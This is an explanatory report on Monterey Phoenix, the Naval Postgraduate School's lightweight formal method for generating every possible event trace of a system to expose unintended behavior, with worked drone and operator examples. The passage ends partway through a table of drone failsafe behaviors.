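# Monterey Phoenix: behavior modeling at the Naval Postgraduate School and its use for autonomous systems

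## What is Monterey Phoenix, and where did it come from?

Monterey Phoenix (MP) is a language, a method and a set of free software tools for modeling what a system and its surroundings can do. It comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a graduate university for military officers in Monterey, California. A user writes a short description of what each part of a system can do. The software then generates every sequence of events the description allows, up to a size limit the user sets, and engineers check the results for unintended behavior. Computer scientist Mikhail Auguston created MP, and systems engineer Kristin Giammarco took charge of the software when he retired.

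Designers usually start by writing scenarios of how they expect people to use a system and how it should respond. The finished design nearly always permits behavior that those scenarios leave out. For example, a front door might have a spring closer that pulls it shut after anyone walks through, to keep the heat in, and a lock that latches whenever it shuts, to keep strangers out. The designers expect a resident to take the keys, go out and later unlock the door. But if the resident steps out to collect a parcel and leaves the keys inside, the door shuts and locks the resident out. Testing the closer and the lock separately would not reveal this problem, because each works as intended.

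Combinations like this multiply quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no choices across the parts of a system and the people around it give 1,024 combinations, even before considering the order of events. Giammarco described the difficulty in *NPS Developed Software Detects System Design Errors Early*, a July 2018 Naval Postgraduate School news article: "you can't exclude what you don't think of." Auguston argued in the same article that most errors come from a program's design and architecture rather than its coding, though he gave no figures. He said that designers do the first steps mostly with pencil and paper, and that mistakes made there can become very expensive.

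Standard design diagrams do not solve this by themselves. Giammarco (2018), in *Verification and Validation (V&V) of System Behavior Specifications*, pointed out that a diagram showing all the participants and their interactions together covers only some of the possible behaviors. A diagram can follow every rule of its notation even when the design behind it is incomplete or ambiguous. A system can also meet all its requirements and still permit things its engineers do not want. Philips (2024), an NPS researcher, made a similar complaint in the presentation *Exposing Bad Behavior in Operational Systems*, saying that existing modeling tools record what designers want but give them no clear way to understand what is possible.

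### The basic terms

An *event* in MP is any activity in a model, such as "pick up keys" or "door shuts". An *event trace* is one possible run of the modeled system, recorded as events and the relations between them. The two basic relations are *precedence*, where one event comes before another, and *inclusion*, where one event is part of another, as "turn key" is part of "unlock door". The front door story contains two traces, one with the keys and one without.

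An *actor* is a top-level participant in a model, such as the resident, the closer or the lock. MP's term for an actor is *root event*, because all of that participant's activities sit inside it. The modeler first describes what each actor can do, without regard to the others, and then adds rules that link them, such as that the lock latches only after the door shuts. Giammarco argues that this separation forces people to settle who does what, which general descriptions of activity often leave vague.

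Many MP models describe a *system of systems*, a group of systems that can each operate alone and that people combine for a larger purpose. An example is a drone, its ground station and the ship that recovers it.

*Emergent behavior*, such as the lockout, arises from the interaction of parts, and nobody specified it for any one of them. It can also be welcome. *Monterey Phoenix*, Collins and Giammarco's account of a student program, describes a team that modeled cyberattacks on a jet fuel pipeline and found the supply chain surprisingly resilient. Some attacks would cause side effects that trigger an investigation, although nobody had designed those triggers with cyberattacks in mind.

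Finally, MP is a *lightweight formal method*. Formal methods describe a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer can check statements about it. Heavyweight methods aim to prove that a property always holds, which can take years of expert work. Lightweight methods automatically check a simplified model within limits, without proving the property in general. In MP the limit is the *scope*, which the user sets to cap how many times any repeated event may occur in a trace.

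### What MP covers and what it leaves out

MP can model the behavior of people, organizations, machines, software and the environment. The Naval Postgraduate School describes models ranging from rough mission sketches to detailed designs, and reports that many findings came from the rougher models, before anyone had modeled the system's internal workings. Users can attach numbers to events, such as a probability, duration or cost, and the software calculates totals for a single trace or across all traces.

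The school is direct about the limits. On its home page for the project, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Monterey Phoenix Behavior Modeling*, it lists three things that MP does not do:

- physics-based modeling
- theorem proving
- exhaustive checking of models whose events can repeat without limit

The first of these means that a drone model can include the event "battery runs low" but cannot be used to calculate when that will happen from the wind and the payload. The third applies only to models with repetition. MP can exhaustively check a model in which no event repeats, but if a drone can circle a search area any number of times, MP checks the circuits only up to the scope. NPS adds that MP does not replace tools for matters other than behavior, such as the wiring between physical components.

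MP also relies on people to decide which of the traces it generates could really happen and which are acceptable. In a February 2021 news article from the Naval Postgraduate School, Giammarco compared the process to giving instructions to precocious children, who do what they are told, but in ways the adult did not expect. The adult then learns what unstated assumptions the instructions relied on.

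NPS's claim that the tool needs no specialized training deserves some caution. Megan Mosher, an NPS graduate, said in the 2018 article that she wrote a beginner's guide because many people look at MP, find it too complicated or too much like programming, and give up.

### From debugging to systems engineering

The ideas behind MP began as a way to find faults in computer programs, about two decades before MP was used in systems engineering. In 1991 Auguston published a paper on FORMAN, a language for writing formal annotations to programs. A second paper, in 1995, presented a model of program behavior based on an *event grammar*, a set of rules for which events can occur and in what order.

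In 2003 Auguston, Jeffery and Underwood described a later version of this work, a debugging system for programs in the Unicon language, in *A Monitoring Language for Run Time and Post-Mortem Behavior Analysis and Visualization*. They defined an event as any detectable action while a program runs, such as a procedure call or the evaluation of an expression. Each event has a beginning and an end, so one event can come before another or occur inside it. MP still uses these two relations, called precedence and inclusion.

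The debugging system recorded a program's events as it ran and checked rules against the trace. One rule warned the programmer if a variable was used before any earlier event had assigned it a value. In another example, a search program contained one wrong comparison, "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". A plot of three variables during the run showed the search ending at position 8 of a list instead of the correct position 7. The choice of event grammar limits which bugs the method can detect. MP has the same limit because an activity that the modeler leaves out of the grammar cannot appear in any trace.

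In 2006 Auguston, with Bret Michael and Man-Tak Shing, extended the approach from programs to their surroundings. Their paper used models of an environment's behavior to automate testing and assess safety. The first papers on MP appeared in 2009, including "Monterey Phoenix, or how to make software architecture executable", written for a programming conference. Software architecture is the division of a program into components and the way these interact, and architects mostly describe it in diagrams and prose. In debugging, an event grammar described the structure of traces produced by a real program. Auguston reversed this in MP, where the software generates traces from the grammar before there is a program.

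The actors don't have to be software. In 2010 Auguston published a paper with the systems engineer Clifford Whitcomb that applied the method to whole systems, and another with Whitcomb and Giammarco that covered system and software architecture together. According to her NPS profile, Giammarco had joined the school as a lecturer in 2009, after eight years as an engineer at an Army communications and electronics center at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. In 2013 she and Auguston wrote a paper titled "Well, you didn't say not to!", which fits her later comparison with children. Other researchers applied MP to business processes, naval gun safety and software cost estimation.

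Auguston built several prototypes between 2009 and 2015. MP-Firebird, which runs in a web browser, has been open to the public since 2015. MP-Gryphon, which users install on their own computers, became open source in 2020. The two look similar, with a text editor on the left, a graph of the current trace in the middle and a column for moving between traces on the right. A separate program, the engine, generates the traces. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Monterey Phoenix* code site keeps the engine separate from the user interfaces so that programmers can change one without changing the other. The engine relies on RIGAL, a specialized language for writing compilers. The school's *Monterey Phoenix STEM Research Participation Program*, an undated call for student developers, warns applicants that few online resources exist for learning RIGAL.

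By February 2021, Auguston had retired and handed the software to Giammarco. Auguston died in 2025. NPS ends its description of MP with his birth and death dates and his motto, "Behavior is the King! Keep Going!"

### Users and sponsors

Most of the people who have worked with MP are students and researchers at NPS. The school's *Documentation* page lists 25 theses, dissertations and capstone reports from December 2010 to September 2023. Many are about drones or naval weapons, but others cover supply chains for protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic and decisions by emergency responders. Elsewhere, faculty at the US Military Academy at West Point have used MP in research with cadets. A researcher at the National Institute of Standards and Technology has worked with a volunteer engineering group on a platform for finding alternative suppliers when normal supply chains fail.

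The largest trial with beginners was a 2020 internship that the National Security Agency (NSA) ran with NPS. Sixty students from 15 universities worked online and part-time for four weeks, in groups on subjects such as insider threats and teams of humans and robots. None of the students had used MP before, and neither had most of the experts who guided them. They had two modeling sessions a week, each lasting one to two hours. Collins and Giammarco report that the teams found 11 unexpected emergent behaviors. This is fair evidence that beginners from many fields can make some progress with MP in a month, given regular coaching. The account describes no comparison group, so it is little help in judging whether the teams would have found the same behaviors on paper. Collins and Giammarco also worked for the agency and the school that ran the program.

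Funding for MP has come largely from the US defense establishment. In 2018 NPS listed among MP's sponsors the Office of Naval Research, Naval Air Systems Command, and the Systems Engineering Research Center, a network of universities that does research for the Defense Department. Naval Air Systems Command buys and supports the Navy's aircraft, and its staff needed a way to judge specifications earlier. One aim was to find gaps in the requirements before the government signs a contract (Giammarco, Carlson, Blackburn and colleagues, 2018). The Naval Research Program later paid for a study of MP in purchasing decisions, sponsored by a Marine Corps headquarters office. For that study, Giammarco (2022) drew on models from another summer internship in *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix*.

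### The tools in 2026

Public development has slowed, though people at NPS have kept working with MP. The newest announcement on the project's home page, dated January 14, 2022, is about display options in Firebird such as a dark mode. The newest numbered version of Gryphon, the Naval Postgraduate School's *v1.3.0_beta_1* (2024), is a beta released on March 28 of that year. It was still the latest version on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Gryphon* code page in July 2025, when the most recent changes shown there were about eight months old.

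The project is more active than it looks from its home page. Philips presented new work with MP in November 2024, and the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) has revised its description of the project at least once since Auguston's death. That description still refers new users to both Firebird and Gryphon. As of June 2026, NPS listed Giammarco as an associate professor, with courses on modeling emergent behavior and on formal methods for system architecture.

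## How does it generate every possible behavior?

An MP model consists of event grammar rules for each actor and *coordination constraints* that link the actors. The software expands the rules into traces, combines the actors' traces in every possible way, and keeps the combinations that satisfy the constraints.

### Describing one actor

A grammar rule consists of an event's name, a colon and a pattern of smaller events. Whitcomb, Auguston and Giammarco (2015), in *Composition of Behavior Models for Systems Architecture*, list the basic patterns:

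- `A B` is a sequence, in which A happens and then B.
- `( A | B )` is an alternative, in which either A or B happens.
- `[ A ]` makes A optional.
- `(* A *)` repeats A in order, zero or more times. `(+ A +)` does the same but requires A at least once.
- `{ A, B }` is unordered. Both events happen, in either order or at the same time.
- `{* A *}` and `{+ A +}` repeat A without any order, which suits several drones flying at once.

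Modelers can nest these patterns. For example, a drone searching an area might have the rule `Drone: (* Detect ( Track | Resume ) *);`, which means the drone detects an object and then either tracks it or resumes the search, any number of times. Track has no rule of its own here, so MP treats it as a single step. If the details matter later, the modeler can add a rule such as `Track: Zoom_in Record;` without changing the drone's rule.

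That extra rule creates both of MP's basic relations. Zoom_in and Record each lie inside Track (inclusion), and Zoom_in comes before Record (precedence). *Behavior Models for Software Architecture* (Auguston, 2014) sets out ten axioms that every trace must obey. For example, two events cannot each precede the other, and an event cannot precede something that lies inside it. Order also passes down to an event's parts, so if Track precedes Land, Zoom_in does too.

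If neither relation connects two events, they can happen in either order or at the same time. One trace can therefore stand for many timelines. The pattern `{ A, B }` produces a single trace, while `( A B | B A )` produces two. Auguston treats each ordering as a design decision, which the modeler should make only when one event depends on another.

### Linking the actors

The small model below adds an operator, who assesses the objects that the drone tracks.

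```
SCHEMA Drone_and_Operator
ROOT Drone:     (* Detect ( Track | Resume ) *);
ROOT Operator:  (* Assess *);
COORDINATE  $t: Track   FROM Drone,
            $a: Assess  FROM Operator
   DO  ADD $t PRECEDES $a;  OD;
```

The two ROOT lines describe the actors separately. The COORDINATE statement pairs the first Track with the first Assess, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, it adds a relation placing the Track before the Assess. Auguston's report and the chapter by Whitcomb and colleagues both state that this plain form of COORDINATE needs the same number of events on both sides. A run with two Tracks and one Assess therefore cannot appear among the results.

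A constraint can also depend on which alternative each actor chooses. In a code example from the Naval Postgraduate School, one actor chooses A or B and another chooses D or E. The constraint accepts A with D and B with E, and rejects any trace with a different pairing.

MP has two other common ways to restrict combinations. SHARE ALL makes the same event part of two actors. In Auguston's model of a cash withdrawal, the ATM and the bank's database share the event of checking the customer's identity. ENSURE removes traces that fail a condition. Auguston's example is a stack, a pile of data from which a program can remove only what it has already added. The grammar allows "push" (add) and "pop" (remove) in any order, which gives seven traces at scope 2. ENSURE keeps only the four in which every pop has its own earlier push.

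Constraints can also contradict each other. *Monterey Phoenix System and Software Architecture Modeling Language* (Auguston, 2014) gives a model in which two actors share events a and b, but one does a first and the other does b first. No trace can satisfy both orders, so the model generates none. An empty result may therefore indicate a conflict of this kind.

A login example from Whitcomb and colleagues shows why interactions are written separately. They first draw it as an enhanced functional flow block diagram, a standard systems engineering chart of activities and the information that passes between them. In their first version, the system can accept or refuse the user's credentials, but the user responds the same way on every run. A second version gives the user branches too. The notation doesn't make the two sides choose matching branches, so a simulator picks them at random unless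 someone adds a rule. Both versions also assume that the user answers when the system asks for identification.

Adding more user behavior to the diagram would make it larger and easier to get wrong. In the MP version, the user and the system have separate rules, and a few constraints connect the two. The user may give up, and the system may cancel the request after a long wait. *Behavioral Modeling of System Architectures with Monterey Phoenix* (Giammarco, Farah-Stapleton and Auguston, 2014) reports 30 scenarios from this model. The model is based on a five-step written description, from which most readers would probably think of two or three outcomes.

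Separation also lets modelers reuse an actor. Auguston modeled two parts of a compiler, one that splits program text into words and symbols and one that works out the grammar. He then connected them in two ways without changing either model. In one version, all the splitting finishes before the grammar part starts, while in the other, the grammar part requests each word or symbol as it needs it.

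### Building the traces

Auguston describes the generation procedure in three steps:

1. For each actor, generate every possible trace up to the scope.
2. Choose one trace from each actor, with matching numbers of any events that the constraints pair or share.
3. Apply the constraints and the axioms. Keep the combined trace if it satisfies them, discard it if not, and go back to step 2 for the next combination.

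At scope 1 in the drone model, each loop can run once or not at all. The drone has three possible traces: it detects nothing, it detects and tracks an object, or it detects an object and resumes the search. The operator has two, assessing once or doing nothing, so there are six possible pairs. COORDINATE keeps the three in which the number of Assess events equals the number of Track events. It excludes the pair in which the drone tracks an object that the operator doesn't assess, and the two in which the operator assesses something that the drone never tracked.

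The same calculation at larger scopes gives these numbers:

| Scope | Drone traces | Operator traces | All pairs | Pairs left after coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 60 | 15 |

The last column matches the drone's column because, in this model, each drone trace fits exactly one operator trace, the one with the right number of assessments.

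That is a weakness if the engineers want to know what happens when an operator misses something, because the constraint removed exactly those traces. To get them back, the modeler could change the operator's rule to `(* ( Assess | Ignore ) *)` and pair each Track with either event. The model would then give 4, 13 and 40 traces at scopes 1, 2 and 3, including every combination of assessed and ignored objects. The Naval Postgraduate School notes on its *About* page for MP that complete sets of traces often contain the beginnings of unwanted behavior when modelers loosen the constraints.

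If the operator may assess objects in any order, the modeler can use a marked form of COORDINATE that tries every way of matching the Tracks with the Assess events. In the original model, this raises the total at scope 3 from 15 to 24.

### How quickly the number of traces grows

The model has only two actors and four kinds of event, but the drone alone has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 traces at scope *n*. At scope 20 that is 2,097,151 traces, and pairing them with the operator's 21 gives about 44 million combinations.

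Quartuccio (2018), in *Identifying Decision Patterns Using Monterey Phoenix*, makes the same point with an example without loops. Thirty choices in a row, each with two options, have more than 1.07 billion possible outcomes. His model, based on a fatal airliner crash and a death during surgery, covered situations in which a subordinate notices a problem and a leader has to decide whether to listen. It had seven two-option choices and gave 128 traces, which constraints reduced to 12.

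In a teaching example from Philips, one system has five possible outcomes and another has three, which gives 15 combinations. Adding two interactions between the systems reduces these to five. The share that remains depends heavily on the constraints. Philips's example keeps a third of the combinations and the drone model keeps a quarter at scope 3, but a larger model can lose nearly all of them. In 2014 Auguston ran a nine-actor MP model of the design of an MP trace generator at scope 3. Of the 35,100 combinations, 1,328 became traces, or just under 4 percent. The run took about four and a half seconds on a desktop computer.

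The generator's speed depends on avoiding combinations of traces that cannot fit together. For a drone trace with two Tracks, it can go straight to the operator trace with two assessments. To allow this, Auguston's prototype sorted the actors' traces by the number of matching events. Giammarco and colleagues reported search spaces of up to 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take more than 30 years to check at a million a second.

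Scope can also control how many participants there are. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Swarm UAV* example, the repeated event is a whole drone flight, from preflight checks to recovery, so raising the scope adds drones. Revill's *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (2016) uses scope the same way to model a fight between two swarms. At scope 1, with one drone on each side, there are four outcomes: both drones survive, both are destroyed, only the first side's drone survives, or only the second side's does. The number of traces rises steeply with each increase in scope.

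### Is a small scope enough?

The Naval Postgraduate School guarantees that MP's results are *scope-complete*, meaning they contain every trace the model allows up to the chosen scope. The drone model has 15 traces at scope 3, including the seven from scope 2. A user who checks all 15 can establish that a property holds up to scope 3, but needs another argument for larger scopes.

MP's users mostly rely on the *small scope hypothesis*, the conjecture that most errors in a design show up in small examples. It comes from Daniel Jackson, who created the Alloy modeling language. Auguston suggested that three repetitions would be enough for many purposes. Revill expected to see all the failure patterns in his swarm model at around scope 3.

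The Naval Postgraduate School supports this by reporting that users have found many important errors at scopes 1, 2 and 3. This is good evidence that small scopes are worth running, but weaker evidence that larger ones would add little, because users who stop at scope 3 can't find errors that appear only at scope 4 or higher.

Giammarco tested the hypothesis more directly in her 2012 dissertation, which Revill summarizes. She used Alloy's analysis tool to check properties of an architecture model at scopes from 3 to 20. The number of variables and the solving time grew exponentially with scope. Through manual inspection and automatic checks, she found no behavior at scope 20 that was absent at scope 3.

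This result is encouraging, but one model cannot establish a rule about most errors in most designs. Some models do the same thing on each repetition, and any of these would pass the test. Scope also limits repetitions in MP, whereas in Alloy it limits how many objects of each type exist. A stronger test would be to collect many MP models with faults that people had found by other means, then record the smallest scope at which each fault appears.

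Scope 3 can miss a fault. Suppose the drone saves one image each time it tracks an object, but its memory holds only three, so the fourth image overwrites the first. At scope 3 no trace contains four Tracks, so none of the 15 traces contains the fault. At scope 4 the coordinated model has 31 traces, and only one contains the fault.

Auguston's own examples include such a case, a message buffer that overflows when more than a set number of messages are waiting. With his example limit of three, an overflow needs four messages, so a user who ran the model at his suggested three repetitions would never see one.

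Faults like these come from a number in the design, such as a memory size or a limit on retries, which a modeler can look for in advance. The modeler can then raise the scope above that number or shrink the number in the model. If the model has room for only one image, for example, the overwriting appears at scope 2. MP also lets the modeler set a range for a single loop, such as `(* <1..3> A *)`, so a suspicious loop can run longer without extending the others.

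Scope 1 is riskier still, because no loop can run twice. An example from the Naval Postgraduate School links events even when they fall in different cycles of a loop. At scope 2, two of its traces contain a deadlock, in which each part waits for the other and neither can continue.

### Using a model checker

Some researchers have translated MP models for use in a *model checker*, a program that explores the states a system can be in and the steps between them. Jiexin Zhang and colleagues presented a translation in 2012. Songzheng Song and colleagues followed with one that handles probabilities, which used a model checker called PAT and appeared in a 2016 journal issue. Auguston called these the first prototypes. The work involved a group at the National University of Singapore.

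The change matters most for loops. Each time the drone finishes with an object, its trace gets longer, but the drone returns to the same searching state. Once a model checker has explored that state and everything that can follow from it, it has covered any number of repetitions, so it can prove some properties without a scope. MP's own checks work on finished traces, but a model checker can also check claims about runs that never end, such as the claim that the operator eventually assesses every object the drone tracks.

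This only works if the number of states is finite and small enough to explore. In the drone model, the operator can fall any number of objects behind, and each backlog size is a different state. Someone would first have to cap the backlog, which is a limit much like a scope.

### Adding probabilities

Modelers write probabilities in front of the options in an alternative, so `( [0.3] Track | [0.7] Resume )` means that the drone tracks 30 percent of the objects it detects. The basic method for calculating the probability of a whole trace is to multiply the probabilities of its choices. If the drone detects exactly two objects, it tracks both with probability 0.09, one with probability 0.42 and neither with probability 0.49.

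This multiplication assumes the choices are independent, but a drone that has used up its battery on the first object may be less likely to track the second. The modeler must also decide how likely each number of repetitions is, since the figures above cover only runs with two detections.

Coordination can change probabilities in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the drone detects one object, then tracks it with probability 0.3 or resumes with probability 0.7, while the operator's rule gives a probability of 0.8 to assessing something and 0.2 to doing nothing. The constraint keeps only Track with Assess, at 0.24, and Resume with no assessment, at 0.14. These add up to 0.38 because the constraint excludes the other combinations. If the modeler rescales them to add up to 1, the probability of tracking becomes 0.63, more than twice the 0.3 in the drone's rule.

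The software can calculate a precise figure for each scenario, but that figure also depends on how reliable the original probabilities are. Giammarco's slides for a Naval Postgraduate School study of naval operations near contested coasts describe the probabilities as notional, meaning that they were placeholders.

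## How do engineers use it to find behavior nobody intended?

Engineers start with a loose model, read the traces it allows, and tighten it when a trace contains something they don't want. The cycle has five steps:

1. Describe what each actor can do, including people and the environment, with few rules linking them.
2. Generate the traces at a small scope.
3. Read the traces and look for anything surprising or missing.
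4. Decide whether each surprise is welcome, acceptable or unwanted.
5. Turn the decision into a requirement for the real system, change the model to match and run it again.

In a simple example from her 2015 master's thesis at NPS, Joanne Pilcher modeled an order processing system in which orders should end in delivery or cancellation. In one trace, the system went into a waiting state after a cancellation, and the order hung there. Giammarco (2017), in *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods*, drew from this the requirement that the system must end every transaction it starts as either cancelled or delivered. She wrote that a hanging order would likely inconvenience customers and staff, and could be a security weakness. Her remedy was to change the model's logic so that no sequence could end in the waiting state.

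Many checking tools, such as model checkers, need the user to state a rule first, for example that an order must never hang. MP users can start without one. *Towards the Formal Verification of SysML v2 Models* (Molnár, Graics and colleagues, 2024) explains that users find out what the rules should be by seeing traces that break them.

### Letting the software do some of the reading

Reading every trace works for a few dozen of them. At a minute each, the 1,328 traces from Auguston's nine-actor model would take about 22 hours. Once engineers know what they are looking for, they can write it down as a rule and have the software label the traces that break it. This version of the drone model lets the operator ignore an object and then checks for that:

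```
SCHEMA Missed_Objects
ROOT Drone:     (* Detect ( Track | Resume ) *);
ROOT Operator:  (* ( Assess | Ignore ) *);
COORDINATE  $t: Track                FROM Drone,
            $a: ( Assess | Ignore )  FROM Operator
   DO  ADD $t PRECEDES $a;  OD;
CHECK  #Assess >= #Track
   ONFAIL  SAY("A tracked object was not assessed");
```

- The SCHEMA line names the model.
- The ROOT and COORDINATE lines work as before, except that COORDINATE now pairs each Track with either an Assess or an Ignore.
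- The CHECK line states the rule. The `#` sign counts events, so the trace must contain at least as many Assess events as Track events.
- The ONFAIL line attaches a message to any trace that breaks the rule.

The message appears on six of the 13 traces at scope 2 and 25 of the 40 at scope 3. CHECK leaves the failing traces in place for people to read. In the earlier stack model, it would label the three traces that ENSURE removes. Modelers can also attach a message to a particular event. An example on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Uses* page marks each attempt to remove something from an empty stack.

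Engineers have to read traces even if none fails, because a check covers only what someone thought to test. In one trace from the drone model, the drone detects two objects and tracks neither. The trace passes the check because the operator had nothing to assess, but a search team would probably want to know about it.

### The student findings and the method they led to

NPS students, from high school to graduate level, found unintended behaviors in their own designs before the school had a set method for looking for them. Some of these behaviors could have had serious consequences, although they broke none of the known requirements. Giammarco and Giles (2018) developed a method in response, in *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models Using Lightweight Formal Methods*.

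Giammarco and Giles used examples from four student models in different fields to derive criteria for verification (checking that a model follows its specification) and validation (checking that the behavior is what people want). They built the criteria into a step-by-step review that modelers can apply to any MP model. They left further testing of the method to later work. Their paper won an award at a 2017 systems engineering conference.

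In 2016, Jordan Bryant, a high school student in Maryland, modeled the response to a drug overdose. A bystander may give the patient naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, before a first responder arrives. In one trace, the responder gives the unconscious patient naloxone without knowing about the earlier dose. A second dose can be the right choice if the first hasn't worked, but the responder can't judge that without knowing about the first. This finding led to a requirement that the bystander put a band on the patient's wrist showing the amount and time of the dose.

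That requirement is worth running through the cycle again, because a frightened bystander may forget the band or not have one. If the modeler adds that possibility, some traces will contain a patient who has already had a dose but has a bare wrist, and the responder could wrongly take the bare wrist as a sign that nobody has given one.

Giammarco also lists a 2015 model by a student, Nelson, in which the International Space Station is unaware of a hazard aboard a supply spacecraft that is about to dock. Sometimes engineers find that expected behavior is missing. The Naval Postgraduate School describes a student who noticed a missing scenario in their model of spacecraft communications during docking and corrected the model. An automatic check would have flagged the omission only if someone had already written a rule requiring that scenario.

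Giammarco divides the analysis of a finding into detecting it, classifying it, predicting its consequences and controlling it. She describes the detection of Pilcher's hanging order as automatic. Monterey Phoenix generated the trace automatically, but a person still had to recognize that an order in a waiting state was a problem.

### What a wrong constraint can hide

Constraints make the results short enough to read. Giammarco (2018) gives an example in *Practical Modeling Concepts for Engineering Emergence in Systems of Systems* that has 224 scenarios at scope 3 when nothing links the actors, and six once she adds the interaction constraints. But a mistake in one constraint could remove a scenario that engineers need to see.

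This could easily have happened in the naloxone model if the modeler had added a constraint that the first responder always learns of any earlier dose. That constraint describes what ought to happen, but it would have deleted every trace in which the responder unknowingly gives a second dose. The modeler would not have noticed the loss on the screen, because the software displays only the traces that remain.

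Some constraints state facts, such as that nobody can receive a message before someone sends it, and these are fairly safe to add early. A constraint that the responder always knows about earlier doses states what engineers want to be true. It belongs in the model only if something in the real system, such as a wristband, makes it true, and even then that safeguard can fail.

Giammarco advises relaxing control over the interactions before restricting it. An engineer can run the model with almost no constraints, then add them one at a time and look at what each one removes. For a doubtful constraint, a CHECK is safer because the traces that break it stay visible. This leaves more traces to read, and on a large model engineers may have to drop to scope 1 or 2 to keep the reading manageable.

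Giammarco compares the process to pruning a plant. Engineers thoroughly expose and remove undesired behavior, leaving the desired behavior. They can only do this for behavior that was in the model to begin with.

### Is this really emergence?

A person wrote every event that appears in an MP trace, so it is reasonable to ask whether combining those events with a program counts as discovering emergent behavior.

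Revill describes a case that would have been hard to find with MP. At Crimson Viper, a military exercise in 2010, a small WASP drone was demonstrating search and tracking to senior leaders of DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. A large sea hawk tracked, attacked and disabled the drone. A model without wildlife could not have produced this event at any scope. Revill accepts that wildlife might need to be a separate actor.

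He also argues that MP can help indirectly. A modeler can include a general event such as "environment interferes" without deciding what the interference is. When the event occurs at a critical moment, perhaps just as the drone starts tracking a target, an expert reading the trace may think of specific causes, such as birds.

This is plausible, but most of the credit would go to the expert, and a printed list of hazards might prompt the same thought with less effort. MP's advantage over a list would be that it shows the general event at every point in the mission where the model allows it, including moments that nobody would have picked out. It would take an experiment to find out whether this leads experts to think of more hazards. Revill says only that the general event "may be enough" to inspire ideas.

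Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Revill quotes Dyson's (1997) definition of emergent behavior as whatever nobody can predict by analyzing anything simpler than the whole system. The unknowing second dose fits this reasonably well, since it appears in neither the bystander's rule nor the responder's. Giammarco also calls unexpected behavior "strong" emergence if nobody observes it until simulation, testing or operation, so whether behavior counts as strong depends partly on when people notice it. Philosophers usually reserve the term for behavior that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle. MP can't produce strong emergence in that sense, because it derives every trace from the rules.

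So MP finds unexpected combinations of expected events. This category is narrower than "unknown unknowns", but it includes problems that designers do miss, such as the locked-out resident, the hanging order and the unknowing second dose. The hawk is a different kind of surprise, and engineers need other ways to look for that kind, such as running field trials and consulting people who know the place where the system will operate.

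The hawk example also shows that people can judge the same surprise differently in the fourth step of the cycle. The drone's project team was disappointed, but a DARPA program manager in the audience had been looking for new ways to counter drones, and went back to start a project that trained falcons to attack WASPs.

### How MP compares with SysML

Systems engineers usually describe behavior in the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), whose diagrams show activities, exchanges between parts, changes of state and the ways people use a system. In SysML, engineers draw the interactions themselves, whereas MP generates them from the rules.

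Hall, Le and colleagues (2022) compared MP with SysML in *Assessing Interoperability Between Behavior Diagrams Constructed with Systems Modeling Language (SysML)*, an NPS capstone project that Giammarco advised. They modeled firearm safety and Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an aircraft and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. For Auto GCAS, they compared MP's traces with SysML sequence diagrams of the same scenarios. In one scenario the pilot corrects the flight path in time, and in another the system pulls the aircraft up. They also compared MP's traces with activity and state diagrams.

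MP and SysML differed in details such as how they show parallel events, branch conditions and loops. Hall and colleagues concluded that several simple additions would bring MP's diagrams closer to SysML standards, and that MP could still generate traces automatically. They also proposed that MP add use case diagrams, which show who uses a system and for what. Their comparison covers notation, so it doesn't show whether a team using MP would find more design errors than an equally skilled team drawing SysML diagrams.

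According to the Naval Postgraduate School, MP can produce activity, state and component diagrams from a single model, and engineers can compare these diagrams with ones they drew by hand.

Work on SysML v2, a rebuilt version of SysML, may bring MP and SysML closer. SysML v2 has a standard text form as well as diagrams, and its more exact mathematical meaning makes it easier to connect to checking tools. Molnár and colleagues, including Giammarco and Pamela Dyer of NPS, describe five such tools, including MP-Firebird. They imagine engineers exploring a design's behavior in MP and, once they are confident in it, translating the model into SysML so that other tools can provide the general proofs that MP lacks.

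In 2024, NPS was translating models between MP and SysML v2 to test whether the definitions in SysML v2 meant what their designers intended. A plug-in to generate MP traces inside SysML software was still only planned. Molnár, Graics and colleagues have since shared, in *isse-formal-methods-sysmlv2*, the models for a longer paper that proposes a workflow engineers would run from SysML.

### How much training do users need?

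NPS claims that users need no specialized training. Giammarco and Giles argue more cautiously that the method suits practitioners with basic skills in logic. They base this on how easily students at very different levels exposed unintended behavior.

The student findings show that beginners can succeed, but they are a selection of successes, so they can't be used to estimate how many students built a model and found nothing, or missed a serious problem in their traces. The students also had help. The Naval Postgraduate School bibliography lists Bryant's mentors as Giammarco, who knew MP very well, and an emergency medical technician.

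In his 2019 NPS master's thesis, *Assessing the Usability of Monterey Phoenix Software*, Timothy Gramp took a more direct approach and examined how usable a group of military and civilian defense personnel found the software. Such reports help in judging the editor and the display. They are a weaker guide to whether users will catch a bad trace, since someone can find the software pleasant to use and still miss the problem.

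NPS's claim is most believable for running an example model and changing a few events. Writing constraints is closer to programming, and mistakes in them can hide behavior without warning. Reading the traces takes knowledge of the subject. A paramedic who knows no MP could recognize the problem with the second dose, which an MP expert with no medical knowledge might mistake for good care.

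## What has it revealed about drones and underwater vehicles?

The most detailed findings are about what a vehicle does after something goes wrong. A response that protects one vehicle can make a rescue mission lose its target, while completing the mission can lead a second vehicle into the same danger.

### A search-and-rescue swarm

Revill modeled a group of small fixed-wing drones searching for people in distress. His model of the full mission had so many participants and interactions that inserting failures into it would have taught him little, so he cut it down to three actors:

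- The operator starts the mission, assesses the objects that the drones track and orders the drones back.
- The swarm contains one or more drones, each of which detects objects and either tracks them or resumes the search.
- The environment presents objects for the drones to detect.

He then added seven failures, each with its own failsafe behavior.

| Failure | First response | If that works | If it doesn't |
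|---|---|---|---|
| Control surface, such as a rudder | Reboot its controller, then move the part through its full range | Return to launch | Controlled crash |
| Autopilot | Take manual control | Return to launch | Controlled crash |
| GPS lost | Try to reconnect for 20 seconds | Return to launch | Controlled crash |
| Drone leaves its permitted area | Take manual control | Return to launch | Controlled crash |
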